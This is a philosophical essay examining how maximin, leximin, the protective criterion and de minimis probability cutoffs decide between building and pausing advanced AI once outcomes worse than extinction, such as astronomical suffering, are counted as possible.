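# Which Worst Cases Count? Possibility Cutoffs and the Risk of Astronomical Suffering in Building or Pausing AI

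## What is maximin, and why does it need a list of possible outcomes?

Maximin is a rule for choosing between options when the chooser does not know what each one will lead to. The chooser finds the worst possible outcome of each option, then takes the option whose worst outcome is least bad (Mandle 2015, *Maximin rule of choice*). The name abbreviates the Latin *maximum minimorum*, the greatest of the minimums. Philosophers know the rule mostly through John Rawls, who drew on it in *A Theory of Justice* (revised edition, 1999) to argue for his principles of a just society. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles* reports that, in debates on environmental policy, several writers have used maximin to state precisely the idea that people should guard against serious harm before anyone has proved that the harm will come.

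Maximin seems well suited to decisions about artificial intelligence. AI companies have acknowledged that their technology could someday destroy humanity, as Swenson (2026) reported in *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models*, and there is no record of past cases from which to work out the odds. Maximin would recommend a halt if the worst possible outcome could come only from building AI. But halting also has worst cases, and some conceivable outcomes are worse than the end of humanity. Maximin's recommendation therefore depends on which of these outcomes the chooser counts as possible.

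The formula makes this plain. Let *a* be an option and O(*a*) its possibility set, meaning the outcomes that the chooser counts as possible for that option. Let u(*o*) be the value of an outcome *o*, with higher numbers for better outcomes. Under maximin the chooser takes the option *a* with the highest value of

min { u(*o*) : *o* ∈ O(*a*) }

which is the value of the worst outcome in the set. No probability appears anywhere. The distances between outcomes do not matter either: the chooser only has to be able to put the outcomes in order from worst to best.

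The philosopher Stephen Gardiner's *A core precautionary principle* (2006) gives a simple case. Option A leads either to a gift of $100 or to being shot. Option B leads either to a gift of $50 or to a slap on the wrist. Maximin selects B because its worst outcome, the slap, is better than A's worst outcome, the shooting. Raising A's gift to $100 million would not change this, because maximin compares only the worst outcomes.

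Knowing the odds wouldn't change maximin's choice either, and many people disagree with the rule for this reason. In *Knightian Uncertainty in the Regulatory Context*, the legal scholar Cass Sunstein (2024) supposes that A brings the $100 with a probability of 99.99999%, and that B brings the slap with the same probability. A now carries only a one in ten million chance of the shooting and might well seem the better choice, but maximin still favours B.

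Editing the list can change the verdict. Suppose somebody points out that a slap can break the skin and lead to fatal sepsis, and that a slow death from sepsis is worse than a quick one from a bullet. If the chooser adds this death to B's possibility set and leaves A's alone, the maximin choice switches from B to A, even though the gifts are the same and nobody has learned anything about likelihoods.

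When a chooser adds an outcome to an option's possibility set, the new minimum is either the old minimum or the value of the added outcome, whichever is lower. Adding outcomes can therefore never raise an option's minimum, and removing them can never lower it. Forgetting outcomes better than the minimum does not affect the choice, but forgetting a single worse one can reverse it. So the list does not have to be complete, but the chooser has to be confident that it omits nothing worse than the worst outcome on it, which is difficult with a new technology.

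### Risk, uncertainty and ignorance

Decision theorists distinguish three kinds of incomplete knowledge. Under *risk*, the chooser knows the possible outcomes and can assign a probability to each. Under *uncertainty*, the chooser knows the possible outcomes but has no probabilities for them, or only probabilities too imprecise to mean much. Under *ignorance*, the chooser does not know all the possible outcomes. Uncertainty with no probabilities at all is called Knightian uncertainty, after the economist Frank Knight, who distinguished measurable risk from unmeasurable uncertainty in 1921.

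Sunstein illustrates the difference with an urn of 250 balls. A player draws one ball, winning $1,000 if it is blue and paying $1,000 if it is green. The player has no information about how many balls are blue, which makes this Knightian uncertainty. If the owner of the urn announces that 100 balls are blue and 150 are green, the player faces a risk and can calculate the odds. If the owner will not reveal which colours are in the urn or what each colour costs, the player is in ignorance and could owe any amount.

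Real cases often fall between ordinary risk and pure Knightian uncertainty. A chooser may know only that the probability of some disaster lies between 1% and 10%. Sunstein calls this bounded uncertainty, and it becomes more like ordinary risk as the range narrows. He concedes that pure Knightian uncertainty is rare in regulation, and some economists deny that it exists at all. Milton Friedman held that we may treat people as if they assigned a numerical probability to every conceivable event, because their choices imply such numbers. Sunstein replies that one can extract a number from anybody's choices, even those of his two Labradors, but that this doesn't make the number worth acting on. When he asks how probable it is that AI will cause horrific harm within the next 50 years, he tries 10%, 20%, 40% and 60% and sees no basis for preferring one to another.

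Maximin belongs to the middle condition, between risk and ignorance. Under risk, the chooser has an obvious alternative: multiply the value of each outcome by its probability, add up the products, and take the option with the highest total. Maximin does not use those probabilities. Under ignorance, the chooser cannot say what O(*a*) contains, so its minimum is undefined for them.

Rawls was aware of this second limit. His argument concerns an imaginary meeting, the original position, at which people choose the principles of their society without knowing what place in it they will occupy. Maximin roughly describes how they would reason, since they would want principles they could tolerate even if an enemy assigned them their places. But they cannot list the circumstances they might face, or foresee how each principle would work out in them. A table of gains and losses would assume they know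 more than they do, so Rawls wrote only of "a relation to" the maximin rule.

Advanced AI probably falls between uncertainty and ignorance, because people can name several disasters it might cause but hardly anyone would claim to have named them all.

### Rawls's three conditions

Nobody in this literature defends maximin as a rule for every occasion. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates why with a choice between one option that yields 7 or 6 and another that yields 15 or 5. Maximin favours the first, giving up a possible gain of 8 to avoid a possible loss of 1. Rawls considered a more extreme series of cases, in which the first option yields either 0 or *n* and the second yields either 1/*n* or 1. When *n* is 1,000, someone following maximin turns down a possible 1,000 to be sure of at least a thousandth. Rawls admitted that following the rule must become irrational at some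 point as *n* grows.

He therefore confined it to situations with three features:

1. The chooser cannot know the likelihoods of the outcomes, or has only extremely insecure estimates of them.
2. The chooser cares very little for what he might gain above the minimum that maximin secures.
3. The other options have outcomes that one can hardly accept.

The three features support one another, and the case for the rule is strongest when all of them hold most fully. Gardiner used them to build a precautionary principle for problems such as climate change, and added a fourth condition, that the outcomes be in some sense realistic.

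The first condition answers economists' familiar objection that only an infinitely risk-averse person would follow maximin, since anyone else would accept a slightly worse worst case for a large enough gain. Sunstein replies that this objection assumes probabilities, which are unavailable under Knightian uncertainty. Still, Sunstein (2020), in *Maximin*, calls the rule a terrible idea for regulation in general, because it is likely to reduce well-being, and finds it attractive only in special circumstances, which may include Knightian uncertainty.

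For AI, the second condition is the hardest to meet. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the leading AI developer Anthropic, believes that AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years (*We Must Pace the Frontier*, 2026). Someone with one of those diseases cares more than "very little" about what lies above the present minimum. A defender of maximin can answer that the condition is comparative. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Aldred (2013) reads it as a claim about incommensurability, meaning that some outcomes are so bad that no gain could outweigh them. If human extinction is one of these, a person may want the cures badly and still refuse to risk everyone's life to get them. That seems a fair reading of the condition, but it makes the case for maximin depend almost entirely on the third condition, and so on which terrible outcomes are on the list.

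Rawls's reply to his own series of cases also depends on the list of possible outcomes. He argued that the cases cannot arise, because the possibilities open to a real society are too restricted to include them, and not that maximin gets them right. So even in its best-known use, maximin gives sensible answers partly because somebody has first decided what is possible.

### Building, pausing and outcomes worse than extinction

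*Building* means continuing to develop more capable AI. *Pausing* means halting that development, either temporarily or permanently. Politicians and campaigners are pressing for both kinds of pause. On 23 September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar unveiled a bill that combines them. Their summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, proposes a permanent ban on artificial superintelligence, which it defines as AI that can match or exceed human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, or that could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. Other advanced development would stop until a new federal agency had rules and a review process in place. In *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, Cappelletti (2026) judged the bill unlikely to pass the Republican-controlled Congress and described President Trump as resistant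 to more oversight.

The Democrats have since won back Congress in the November midterms. Swenson reported that on 12 November four advocacy groups asked a court in San Francisco to stop Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI division from developing or deploying new models.

Many of the warnings from within the AI industry focus on slowing development, which still counts as building AI. Amodei wants companies to improve their models more slowly. In *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), 1,386 employees of AI companies asked the US government to support an international effort to create the tools that a deliberate slowdown would need.

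Now suppose that the worst thing building can bring is *extinction*, the death of every human being, and that the worst thing pausing can bring is the loss of AI's benefits. The choice then looks like this:

| | Advanced AI would stay under control | Advanced AI would escape control |
|---|---|---|
| **Building** | Great benefits | Extinction |
| **Pausing** | Benefits lost | Benefits lost, extinction avoided |

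In the table, the worst outcome of building AI is extinction, and the worst outcome of pausing is lost benefits. Those lost benefits may include millions of people dying of diseases that AI would have cured, but that is still better than everyone dying. Maximin therefore favours pausing, for the same reason that it favoured the $50 over the $100. The table is biased towards pausing because it leaves out other ways that a world without advanced AI could destroy itself, but as an argument about AI alone it still has force. The argument requires only that extinction be possible if AI is built, with no estimate of how likely it is.

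The table also assumes that nothing is worse than extinction. *Astronomical suffering*, which is suffering on a scale far beyond all that has occurred on Earth, would be worse on most views that give suffering great weight. A risk of it is called an *s-risk*. The victims might be people, animals or, if they can exist, computer programs that feel. Extinction would end human lives and whatever was good in them but leave no human in pain, whereas astronomical suffering would leave vast numbers of beings in lives worse than no life at all, perhaps for a very long time.

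Once a chooser admits outcomes of this kind, the table no longer determines which option maximin favours. If astronomical suffering is possible only under building, maximin still favours pausing. If it is possible only under pausing, maximin favours building, even though building might kill everyone. Amodei warns that declining to build may simply leave AI in the hands of authoritarian powers, and a chooser could imagine this leading to something worse than extinction. If astronomical suffering is possible under both options, maximin favours the one whose worst case is less bad, and neither if they are equally bad. A chooser who requires only that an outcome be possible will find it hard to admit such suffering for one option but not the other.

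## Do building and pausing tie if every conceivable outcome counts?

Suppose a chooser sets the lowest possible bar and counts an outcome as possible whenever somebody can conceive of it. The argument that building and pausing then tie has four steps:

1. An option's possibility set contains every outcome that somebody can conceive of the option leading to.
2. People can conceive of building leading to the worst suffering there could be, and they can conceive of pausing leading to it too.
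3. The worst outcomes in the two sets are therefore equally bad.
4. Maximin therefore ranks building and pausing as equal.

Let *w* be the worst conceivable outcome. If O(building) and O(pausing) both contain *w*, the minimum utility of each option is u(*w*). This is a *tie at the bottom*, meaning that every option has an equally bad worst outcome, so maximin cannot rank them.

Because maximin ignores the odds, evidence does very little to break such a tie. The options stay tied as long as someone can conceive of a route from each to *w*. *Precautionary Principle vs. Expected Values*, an essay on the website Reducing Suffering, gives an example with the same structure. A company develops two pesticides and runs one preliminary study on each. Pesticide A looks very likely to cause cancer, while pesticide B shows no sign of it. A regulator who assumes the worst about every chemical not yet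 proven safe has to treat both as serious carcinogens, regardless of the studies.

### Manson's catastrophe principle

Philosophers worked out this problem in debates about environmental policy. *The Lack of Clarity in the Precautionary Principle* (Turner and Hartzell, 2004) describes a 2002 analysis by Neil Manson, who held that every version of the precautionary principle has three parts. A damage condition specifies the harm that an activity might do. A knowledge condition specifies how much people must know about the link between the activity and the harm. A remedy specifies what they should then do, such as banning the activity or funding research into alternatives.

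In the version Manson called the *catastrophe principle*, the harm is catastrophic and the knowledge condition is mere epistemic possibility, which means that the harm could happen for all anyone knows. He objected that, for all anyone knows, the remedy could also be catastrophic. *Pascalian Wagering and Catastrophic Risk* (Rendall 2017) repeats Manson's example, in which cuts in greenhouse gas emissions could conceivably cause a worldwide depression, then the rise of militarist regimes, then global nuclear war. Someone who demands the cuts because warming might be catastrophic would have to reject them by the same principle.

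The objection resembles an older one to Pascal's wager. In the seventeenth century, Blaise Pascal argued that people should try to believe in God because any chance of eternal bliss outweighs the small burdens of belief. Critics answered that there might be other gods. In Turner and Hartzell's version, God might reward those who fit their beliefs to the evidence and severely punish those who believe in order to avoid future harm. If such a god is possible, belief and unbelief could both lead to hell, so the wager no longer gives a reason to prefer either.

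Pascal's problem and maximin's problem have different causes, though. Pascal's reasoning uses probabilities, but infinity multiplied by any probability above zero is still infinity, so a likely hell and an absurdly unlikely one count the same. Rendall thinks climate policy can avoid this problem. The loss from human extinction would be enormous but finite, so probabilities still matter, and high emissions are much more likely than emissions cuts to impoverish future generations permanently. That seems right for anyone who weighs outcomes by their probability, but it doesn't help a follower of maximin, who ignores probabilities even when the stakes are finite.

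Maximin also differs from the catastrophe principle in that it always permits at least one option. The catastrophe principle forbids any activity that might be catastrophic, so if both acting and not acting might be, it forbids both, and nobody can obey it. Sunstein (2003) made a similar complaint about the precautionary principle, calling it "literally paralyzing" because every step, including inaction, creates some risk. When building and pausing tie, maximin permits either but gives no reason to prefer one to the other.

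### Does anyone count every conceivable outcome?

Few people would count every conceivable outcome in practice. Sandin, Peterson and colleagues (2002), in *Five charges against the precautionary principle*, consider the worry that taking tomorrow off might, through some chaotic chain of causes, start a world war. Going to work might start one too. They answer that the precautionary principle doesn't require precautions where there is no particular evidence of a hazard, and that they could find no authoritative version of the principle that requires them in such cases.

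This is a good defence of the precautionary principle, but it depends on rejecting the premise that every conceivable outcome counts. It also doesn't settle how much evidence is enough. Turner and Hartzell point out that if we raise the knowledge condition so that people need good evidence of a threat before taking precautions, they can no longer use the principle in the uncertain cases for which its supporters devised it.

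Hansson (1997), in *The Limits of Precaution*, reached much the same result for maximin itself, which he treated as a formal version of the precautionary principle. He concluded that what precaution recommends depends on which scenarios count as possible. Choosers have to exclude remote scenarios, and it is hard to find a principled place to draw the line. He also concluded that precaution must be symmetrical, which for AI means applying the same standard to the dangers of building and the dangers of pausing. An advocate of a pause who counts every imaginable AI disaster, but requires evidence for the dangers of a pause, will get a clear verdict from maximin because of that double standard.

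Plausible scenarios can also produce ties. *Pascal and decision theory*, a 2003 book chapter, describes a similar puzzle with two models that are both supposed to be plausible. In one, a model of the atmosphere, humanity dies out unless people burn far less fossil fuel. In the other, a model of society, burning less causes an economic collapse, which leads to nuclear war and a nuclear winter that kills everyone. Excluding bizarre possibilities would not break this tie.

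### Are the two worst cases equally bad?

The argument also assumes that building and pausing share the same worst outcome. The easiest defense of this assumption is that people can abandon either course. A government might secretly break a pause and build the AI that the pause was supposed to prevent. A war might cut AI development short and leave behind any tyranny that someone fears from a pause. If every conceivable outcome counts, it is hard to find a final outcome that only one option could lead to.

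An advocate of pausing could reply that only a halt that holds forever counts as a pause. The worst case of such a pause may well be milder than that of building. A dictator without advanced AI could torment billions of people, but a civilisation with vast computing power might create far more victims, if computer programs can suffer. Maximin would then favour pausing. But governments can only attempt a permanent pause, and the possible outcomes of an attempt include failure.

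Even so, the two minima are exactly equal only if there is a limit to how bad things can get, set perhaps by the matter and time available, and if both options could conceivably reach it. (If badness had no limit, neither possibility set would contain a worst outcome, and the minimum would not exist.)

Without an agreed limit on which outcomes count, people end up comparing imagined worst cases. Suppose one side describes an AI that keeps a trillion minds in agony for a million years. The other side describes a pause that breaks down and leaves a dictator in control of a similar AI, with a trillion and one victims. Maximin then favours building, even though the difference is only one victim. The first side can reverse the verdict by adding two victims to its own scenario. Pascal's critics could respond to him in the same way. Rendall imagines jealous gods who reserve a special section of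 hell for believers in a rival.

Either side can adapt any story the other invents, so the result of a contest like this depends on who spoke last and is not a reason to build or to pause.

Hansson also requires that outcomes be comparable in value, so that a chooser can tell which is worst. A thousand-year tyranny over ten billion people and a brief torment of a trillion simple computer programs may not be comparable. If they aren't, maximin can't rank the options, which is different from ranking them as equal. If two worst cases are equally bad, sparing a single victim in one of them breaks the tie, but if they can't be compared, sparing one victim usually doesn't make clear which is worse.

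### Breaking the tie with leximin

Maximin can rank two options equally even when one is plainly better. Fortemps and Pirlot (2004), in *Conjoint axiomatization of Min, DiscriMin and LexiMin*, give an example with five workers, each of whom rates an assigned task between 0 and 1. One allocation produces ratings of 0.4, 0.5, 0.6, 0.6 and 0.6. Another produces 0.4, 0.5, 0.6, 0.7 and 0.7. The second is better for two workers and worse for nobody, but maximin ranks them equally because the lowest rating in both is 0.4.

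An obvious way to break the tie is to compare more than the worst outcomes. Under *leximin*, short for lexicographic maximin, the chooser orders each option's outcomes from worst to best and compares the worst ones. If those are equal, the chooser compares the second-worst, then the third-worst, and so on until there is a difference. In *Decision-Making Under Ignorance with Implications for Social Choice*, the economist Eric Maskin studied the rule as a way of choosing under complete ignorance.

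To apply leximin to AI, the chooser needs a list of *states*, meaning ways the world might be that settle what each option would lead to. The numbers here are invented:

| | s1: advanced AI would turn cruel | s2: a pause would bring a lasting tyranny | s3: neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Building** | −100 | −10 | +10 |
| **Pausing** | −2 | −100 | +1 |

Both options have a worst outcome of −100, so they tie under maximin. The second-worst outcome is −10 for building and −2 for pausing, so leximin ranks pausing higher.

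Now suppose somebody divides s2 into two states, one in which the tyranny begins on a weekday and one in which it begins at a weekend. Each new state has the same values as the old one. Arranged from worst to best, the outcomes are:

- Building: −100, −10, −10, +10
- Pausing: −100, −100, −2, +1

The second-worst outcome is now −10 for building and −100 for pausing, so leximin favours building, even though nobody has learned anything about AI or tyranny. An advocate of pausing could restore the earlier result by dividing s1 in the same way. In general, if people divide s1 into *m* states and s2 into *n*, leximin favours building when *n* is greater than *m* and pausing otherwise.

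A chooser who adopted leximin for lack of claims about likelihood can't object that a weekday tyranny and a weekend tyranny are together no more likely than a tyranny, even though this is true. Hansson lists sensitivity to how a decision is framed among the limits of precaution. Leximin is worse than maximin in this respect, because dividing a state repeats its values, which can change a leximin ranking but never a minimum.

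Counting repeated values only once doesn't solve the problem. Leximin then favours pausing again, because the extra −100 disappears. But if the weekend tyranny were slightly milder, at −99, pausing would be a little better, yet its second-worst value would now be −99, and the modified rule would favour building. The modified rule is hard to defend because it can rank an option lower as a result of that option improving.

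### The protective criterion

A different refinement of maximin avoids the trouble with dividing states. It is the protective criterion, which the economists Barberà and Jackson (1988), in *Maximin, leximin, and the protective criterion*, compared with the other two rules. Fortemps and Pirlot, who call it DiscriMin, give a convenient definition. The chooser sets aside every state in which the two options have equally good outcomes, then applies maximin to the rest. If D is the set of states in which options *a* and *b* differ, *a* is at least as good as *b* when

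min { *a*(*s*) : *s* ∈ D } ≥ min { *b*(*s*) : *s* ∈ D }

where *a*(*s*) is the value of *a*'s outcome in state *s*.

In the example, building and pausing differ in all three states, so the chooser sets no state aside. Each option's minimum is −100, so they tie. Dividing s2 makes no difference, because it adds another −10 for building and another −100 for pausing, and repeating a value doesn't change the minimum. The protective criterion therefore avoids the reversal, but in this case it does so by leaving the options tied.

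It can break a tie when both options lead to disaster in the same state. If pausing led to −100 in s1 and −2 in s2, the chooser would set s1 aside and compare building's −10 in s2 with pausing's −2, which favours pausing however finely anyone divided the states. But if every conceivable state counts, people can always conceive of one state in which only building leads to the worst suffering and another in which only pausing does. The chooser can't set either state aside, so the options tie again.

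Under this criterion, two options can also tie with a third without tying with each other. Suppose slower building yields −100, −5 and +8 in the three original states. It beats ordinary building, because the two differ only in s2 and s3, where the worst outcome is −5 for slower building and −10 for ordinary building. Yet pausing ties with both. Fortemps and Pirlot prove the general point with a similar example. Treating every tie as "equally good" would therefore lead to a contradiction.

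### Letting another rule decide

A defender of maximin may answer that if building and pausing are equally bad at their worst, the chooser can break the tie with another rule. The chooser might use minimax regret, which compares how much worse each option could turn out than the other, or estimate probabilities and maximise expected utility.

Philosophers have proposed two-step decision procedures of this kind. Stewart's *Deep Uncertainty and Incommensurability* (2024) contrasts two orders for the steps, and its examples of hard choices include whether to slow AI research. Paul Bartha and his co-authors would have people avoid catastrophe first and then maximise expected utility. Stewart explores the reverse order. The chooser first keeps every option that has the highest expected utility on at least one of the probability assignments that seem permissible. The chooser then takes the remaining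 option whose lowest expected utility across all those assignments is highest.

In the AI example, Stewart's procedure breaks the tie between building and pausing only if the chooser excludes some probability assignments. If the chooser excludes none, both options survive the first step, since pausing is best if s1 is certain and building is best if s2 is certain. They then tie because each has a lowest expected utility of −100. If the chooser is confident that s1 has a probability of at most 10%, building's lowest expected utility rises to −19, which is 10% of −100 plus 90% of −10. Pausing's stays at −100, so the procedure favours building. If the 10% limit applies to s2 instead, pausing's lowest expected utility rises to −11.8 while building's stays at −100, so the procedure favours pausing.

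Buchak (2019), in *Weighing the Risks of Climate Change*, recommends giving worse outcomes more weight than their probabilities alone would justify, while still giving some weight to better ones. This rule would make a separate tie-breaker unnecessary in most cases and keep much of the caution that attracts people to maximin, but it too requires probabilities.

The defender is right that a tie is not a contradiction and needn't leave anyone unable to act, but is also conceding that maximin has contributed nothing to the choice. The same problem arises outside AI, because someone can conceive of a catastrophe following from almost any action, including taking a day off work. If all of those catastrophes count, nearly every decision will depend on the second rule. If that rule needs probabilities, a chooser who adopted maximin for lack of them still lacks what they need to decide.

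The reply also rules out the simplest maximin argument for a pause, which requires only that building could kill everyone. An advocate of pausing who accepts the tie has to argue either that the dangers of building are more likely or that some of the dangers of pausing shouldn't count.

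## Can outcomes below a fixed probability be left out?

The most direct way to break the tie is to leave out any outcome that is too improbable. People do something like this all the time. In *Decision Theory and De Minimis Risk*, the philosopher Martin Smith imagines cooking dinner, noticing that an ingredient is missing and wondering whether to drive to the shops. He might think about how long it would take or whether the shops are open, but probably not about the risk of killing someone on the way, which he knows exists but regards as too small to bother with.

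Defenders of the *de minimis principle* turn this habit into a rule that the chooser may ignore a risk if it is small enough, or at least treat it quite differently from other risks. The name comes from the legal maxim *de minimis non curat lex*, "the law does not concern itself with trifles."

Lundgren and Stefánsson (2020), in *Against the De Minimis Principle*, distinguish two versions. In the probability version, which they take from the philosopher Martin Peterson, the chooser ignores an outcome whose probability is below a threshold, however bad the outcome is. In the expected-harm version, which they take from Fiksel (1985), in *Toward a De Minimis Policy in Risk Regulation*, the chooser multiplies the probability by the harm and looks at the product. If *t* and *h* are the two thresholds, the chooser ignores an outcome *o* when

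- Pr(*o*) < *t* (probability version)
- Pr(*o*) × harm(*o*) < *h* (expected-harm version)

These versions give very different results when the harm is enormous. A *hell* here is any outcome that contains astronomical suffering. Suppose an option has a 1 in a billion chance of a hell with a quadrillion victims. Someone who ignores probabilities below 1 in a million will ignore this hell. But the expected number of victims is a million, which exceeds any sensible limit on expected harm. Under Fiksel's version, anyone could keep a far-fetched hell in the comparison by adding victims, so people could again compete to imagine the worst case.

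That contest is much of the reason for wanting a cutoff. Philosophers often motivate cutoffs with *Pascal's mugging*, in which a stranger promises a reward so large that even a tiny chance of getting it seems to justify handing over your wallet. The expected-harm version also requires numbers for how bad each outcome is, whereas maximin requires only a ranking of outcomes. For both reasons, the probability version fits maximin better.

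### Where could the threshold go?

The simplest answer is to name a number, such as 1 in a million. Peterson objected that any such number is arbitrary. Why should people ignore a lifetime risk of 1 in a million but not one of 1.00001 in a million? The proposed numbers also differ widely. The philosopher Petra Kosonen lists several in the interview *Longtermism and Tiny Probabilities*. The eighteenth-century naturalist Buffon suggested 1 in 10,000, because that was the chance of a 56-year-old man dying within a day, which reasonable people usually ignore. Condorcet arrived at 1 in 144,768 by similar reasoning. More recently, Bradley Monton suggested about 1 in 2 quadrillion, which is about 200 billion times smaller than Buffon's figure, though he added that people may reasonably set different thresholds.

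Some writers have looked for a threshold that doesn't depend on anyone's choice. On the *non-detectability view*, a risk is negligible if scientists could never establish afterwards whether the harm had happened. Lundgren and Stefánsson repeat Hansson's counterexample of three substances that each raise the probability of death by half a percentage point. Substance A raises it from almost nothing to 0.5%, B from 1% to 1.5%, and C from 10% to 10.5%. Investigators can identify A's victims individually. With B they can work out that the substance caused about five deaths in every fifteen, but not which five. With C they can't distinguish the extra deaths from random variation. Since the added risk is the same, it is hard to see why people should worry about A and ignore C. A worse problem is that the view makes the risk of extinction negligible, because no scientists would be left to establish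 that it had happened.

On the *natural-occurrence view*, people may ignore a man-made risk that is no greater than the natural risk of the same kind. But some natural risks are worth worrying about, such as radon, a radioactive gas that seeps out of the ground. Lundgren and Stefánsson add that how much of a harm people ought to tolerate doesn't follow from how often it occurs in nature. Some risks also have no natural counterpart. There is no natural rate of extreme suffering in computer programs, for example, so for much of what people fear from AI, the view sets either no threshold or a threshold of zero.

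Peterson's own solution was the *vague-number view*, which holds that there is a limit but it is vague, like the limit between a heap of sand and a few grains. People can disagree about whether 1 in a million is negligible and still agree that 1 in a trillion is. This answers the complaint about 1.00001, because the view does not require a sharp line.

Lundgren and Stefánsson reply that even a vague limit must depend on the context. If 100 people each face a lifetime risk of death of 1 in 10,000, that means 0.01 expected deaths, which they might reasonably ignore. In a world of 10²⁰ people, a risk of 1 in a trillion each would mean 100 million expected deaths. Astronomical suffering may, by definition, involve populations of that size. But a limit that falls as the number of victims rises is much closer to Fiksel's version than to Peterson's, and anyone who adopts it must again deal with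 storytellers who add victims.

Smith thinks a theory of rational choice doesn't have to supply the threshold. The threshold can be an input, like a person's values, and people can infer it from choices that seem clearly reasonable. If someone is right to drive to the shops, for instance, their threshold must be above the risk of a fatal accident on the way. This is a fair answer for a theorist who wants to describe many kinds of decision-maker, but it helps less in a dispute about AI, because each side can choose a threshold that produces the verdict it wants.

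### Small risks that add up

If the threshold depends on how many people are at risk, somebody has to decide which people to count. Lundgren and Stefánsson turn this into a dilemma. Suppose people may ignore a 1 in a million risk of death each if it falls on no more than 10,000 of them. A new chemical would impose that risk on 10 million people, who live in 1,000 towns of 10,000. Each town council calculates about a 1% chance of losing one resident and ignores the risk. Across all the towns, the expected number of deaths is about ten, and at least one death is almost certain.

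A near-certain death is not negligible, so the regulator should decide for everyone at once. But the regulator then has to consider every town, every later year and every other chemical that people may introduce in the meantime, which nobody can do properly. Lundgren and Stefánsson conclude that the principle either leads people to ignore deaths that are practically certain or is too hard to apply.

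Mumpower (1986), in *An Analysis of the de minimis Strategy for Risk Management*, warned that the level of risk people officially ignore can differ widely from the level they end up with, and recommended judging the strategy by the whole portfolio of risks. The book chapter *Dealing with Uncertainty About Risk in Risk Management* gives the example of drinking water that contains hundreds of chemicals, none of which poses an annual cancer risk above 1 in 10 million.

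Ignoring small chances of doing good causes the same trouble. Rethink Priorities' *An Epistemic Defense of Rounding Down* describes a case from Richard Chappell in which an asteroid is about to destroy all life. A billion people could each launch a moderately costly missile with a 1 in a billion chance of deflecting it. If everyone fires and the chances are independent, the chance of deflecting the asteroid is about 63%. But nobody fires if everyone ignores chances below 1 in 100 million.

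A natural reply is to judge the general practice instead of the single act. The forum essay *Some thoughts on fanaticism* uses the example of seatbelts. One drive carries very little risk, but the lifetime odds of dying in a car crash are about 1 in 100, so people can treat wearing a seatbelt as a standing commitment that reduces the larger risk. *Can a knowledge threshold save the de minimis principle?* (Stefánsson and Lundgren, 2022) answers two other defenders, Aven and Seif, who find the principle useful for handling risk in practice. It may well be useful when there are few risks and somebody keeps track of the total.

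With AI, someone has to keep track of how small risks add up. Suppose each major new model carries a 1 in 10 million chance of astronomical suffering (an invented figure). A developer who ignores risks below a threshold of 1 in a million would ignore this one every time, yet after a hundred models the total would be about 1 in 100,000, ten times the threshold. The same could happen with a pause if each year of it carried its own small risk. Since the choice is between building and pausing as whole courses of action, whoever makes it should add up the risks over the whole of each. That avoids dismissing risks one at a time when their total exceeds the threshold, but it requires forecasting every later model, government and war.

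### Putting the threshold into the formula

Smith shows how to combine a threshold with expected utility. Let Pr(*O* | *A*) be the probability that action *A* leads to outcome *O*. The chooser strikes out every outcome whose probability given *A* is below *t*. Let *K* be the proposition that none of the struck-out outcomes happens. The *de minimis expected utility* of *A* is then

DEU(*A*) = Σ Pr(*O* | *A* and *K*) × u(*O*)

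with the sum taken over all the outcomes. Assuming *K* reduces the probability of each struck-out outcome to zero and scales up the others so that they still add up to 1.

Suppose an action has a 1 in 2 million chance of an outcome worth −10 billion and otherwise leads to an outcome worth 1. Its ordinary expected utility is about −4,999. If the chooser ignores outcomes with a probability below 1 in a million, the action is worth 1.

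One of Smith's reasons for wanting such a formula applies especially to maximin. Many people believe that killing an innocent person is wrong no matter how many mild headaches it would prevent. If every headache is equally bad, the usual way to represent this in expected utility theory is to treat the death as infinitely bad. But then even a tiny risk of a death is infinitely bad, so nobody may drive to the pharmacy for a friend's painkillers. If risks below some threshold can be ignored, a person can refuse to kill to prevent any number of headaches and still make the drive.

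Maximin also gives the worst outcome absolute priority, however improbable it is, and the chooser can limit that priority in the same way. The chooser takes the option *a* with the highest value of

min { u(*o*) : *o* ∈ O(*a*) and Pr(*o* | *a*) ≥ *t* }

which is the value of the worst outcome that is at least as probable as *t*. Outcomes that pass are *live*, and the others don't count. There is no need to rescale the remaining probabilities, because maximin makes no further use of them.

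The threshold matters more under maximin than in Smith's formula. An outcome that barely passes it can decide the whole choice under maximin, whereas expected utility weights that outcome by its small probability. If the chooser estimates the chance of a hell at 0.9 in a million when it is really 1.1 in a million, the error might reverse the choice.

### Four routes to hell

Anyone who uses a cutoff also has to decide what counts as one outcome. Smith's example is a man who wants to drill into a wall to hang a painting. One in 10,000 houses like his has asbestos in the walls, which is equally likely to be blue or brown and equally harmful either way. He ignores any outcome with a probability below 1 in 15,000. If he lists blue and brown dust as separate outcomes, each has a probability of 1 in 20,000, so he ignores both and drills. If he lists "asbestos dust" as a single outcome, its probability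 is 1 in 10,000 and he has to take it into account, even though the danger is the same. Smith, following Lee-Stronach, calls this the *disjunction problem*, because "blue or brown" is more probable than either colour alone.

The problem can reverse maximin's verdict on AI. Suppose the threshold is 1 in a million (all the numbers here are invented). Building has four routes to hell, each with a probability of 0.4 in a million. Pausing has one route, with a probability of 1.2 in a million. All the hells are equally bad, and at most one of the routes can happen. The worst other outcome is extinction for building and the loss of AI's benefits for pausing, and both have probabilities well above the threshold.

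| | Routes counted separately | Routes pooled |
|---|---|---|
| **Building** | 0.4 in a million each: no live hell | 1.6 in a million: live hell |
| **Pausing** | 1.2 in a million: live hell | 1.2 in a million: live hell |
| **Maximin favours** | Building | Neither |

If the chooser applies the cutoff to each route separately, the worst outcome that counts is extinction for building and hell for pausing, so maximin favours building, even though building is a third more likely than pausing to end in hell. If the chooser first adds up the probabilities of each option's routes to hell, hell counts for both options and they tie.

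An advocate of pausing can do the same by dividing pausing's single route to hell into two, each with a probability of 0.6 in a million. Both fall below the threshold, so pausing's hell is left out as well. The worst remaining outcomes are then extinction for building and lost benefits for pausing, so maximin favours pausing. The same probabilities can therefore support building, pausing or a tie, depending on how someone divides the outcomes. The threshold introduces this weakness into maximin, since dividing an outcome never changes the minimum when every outcome counts.

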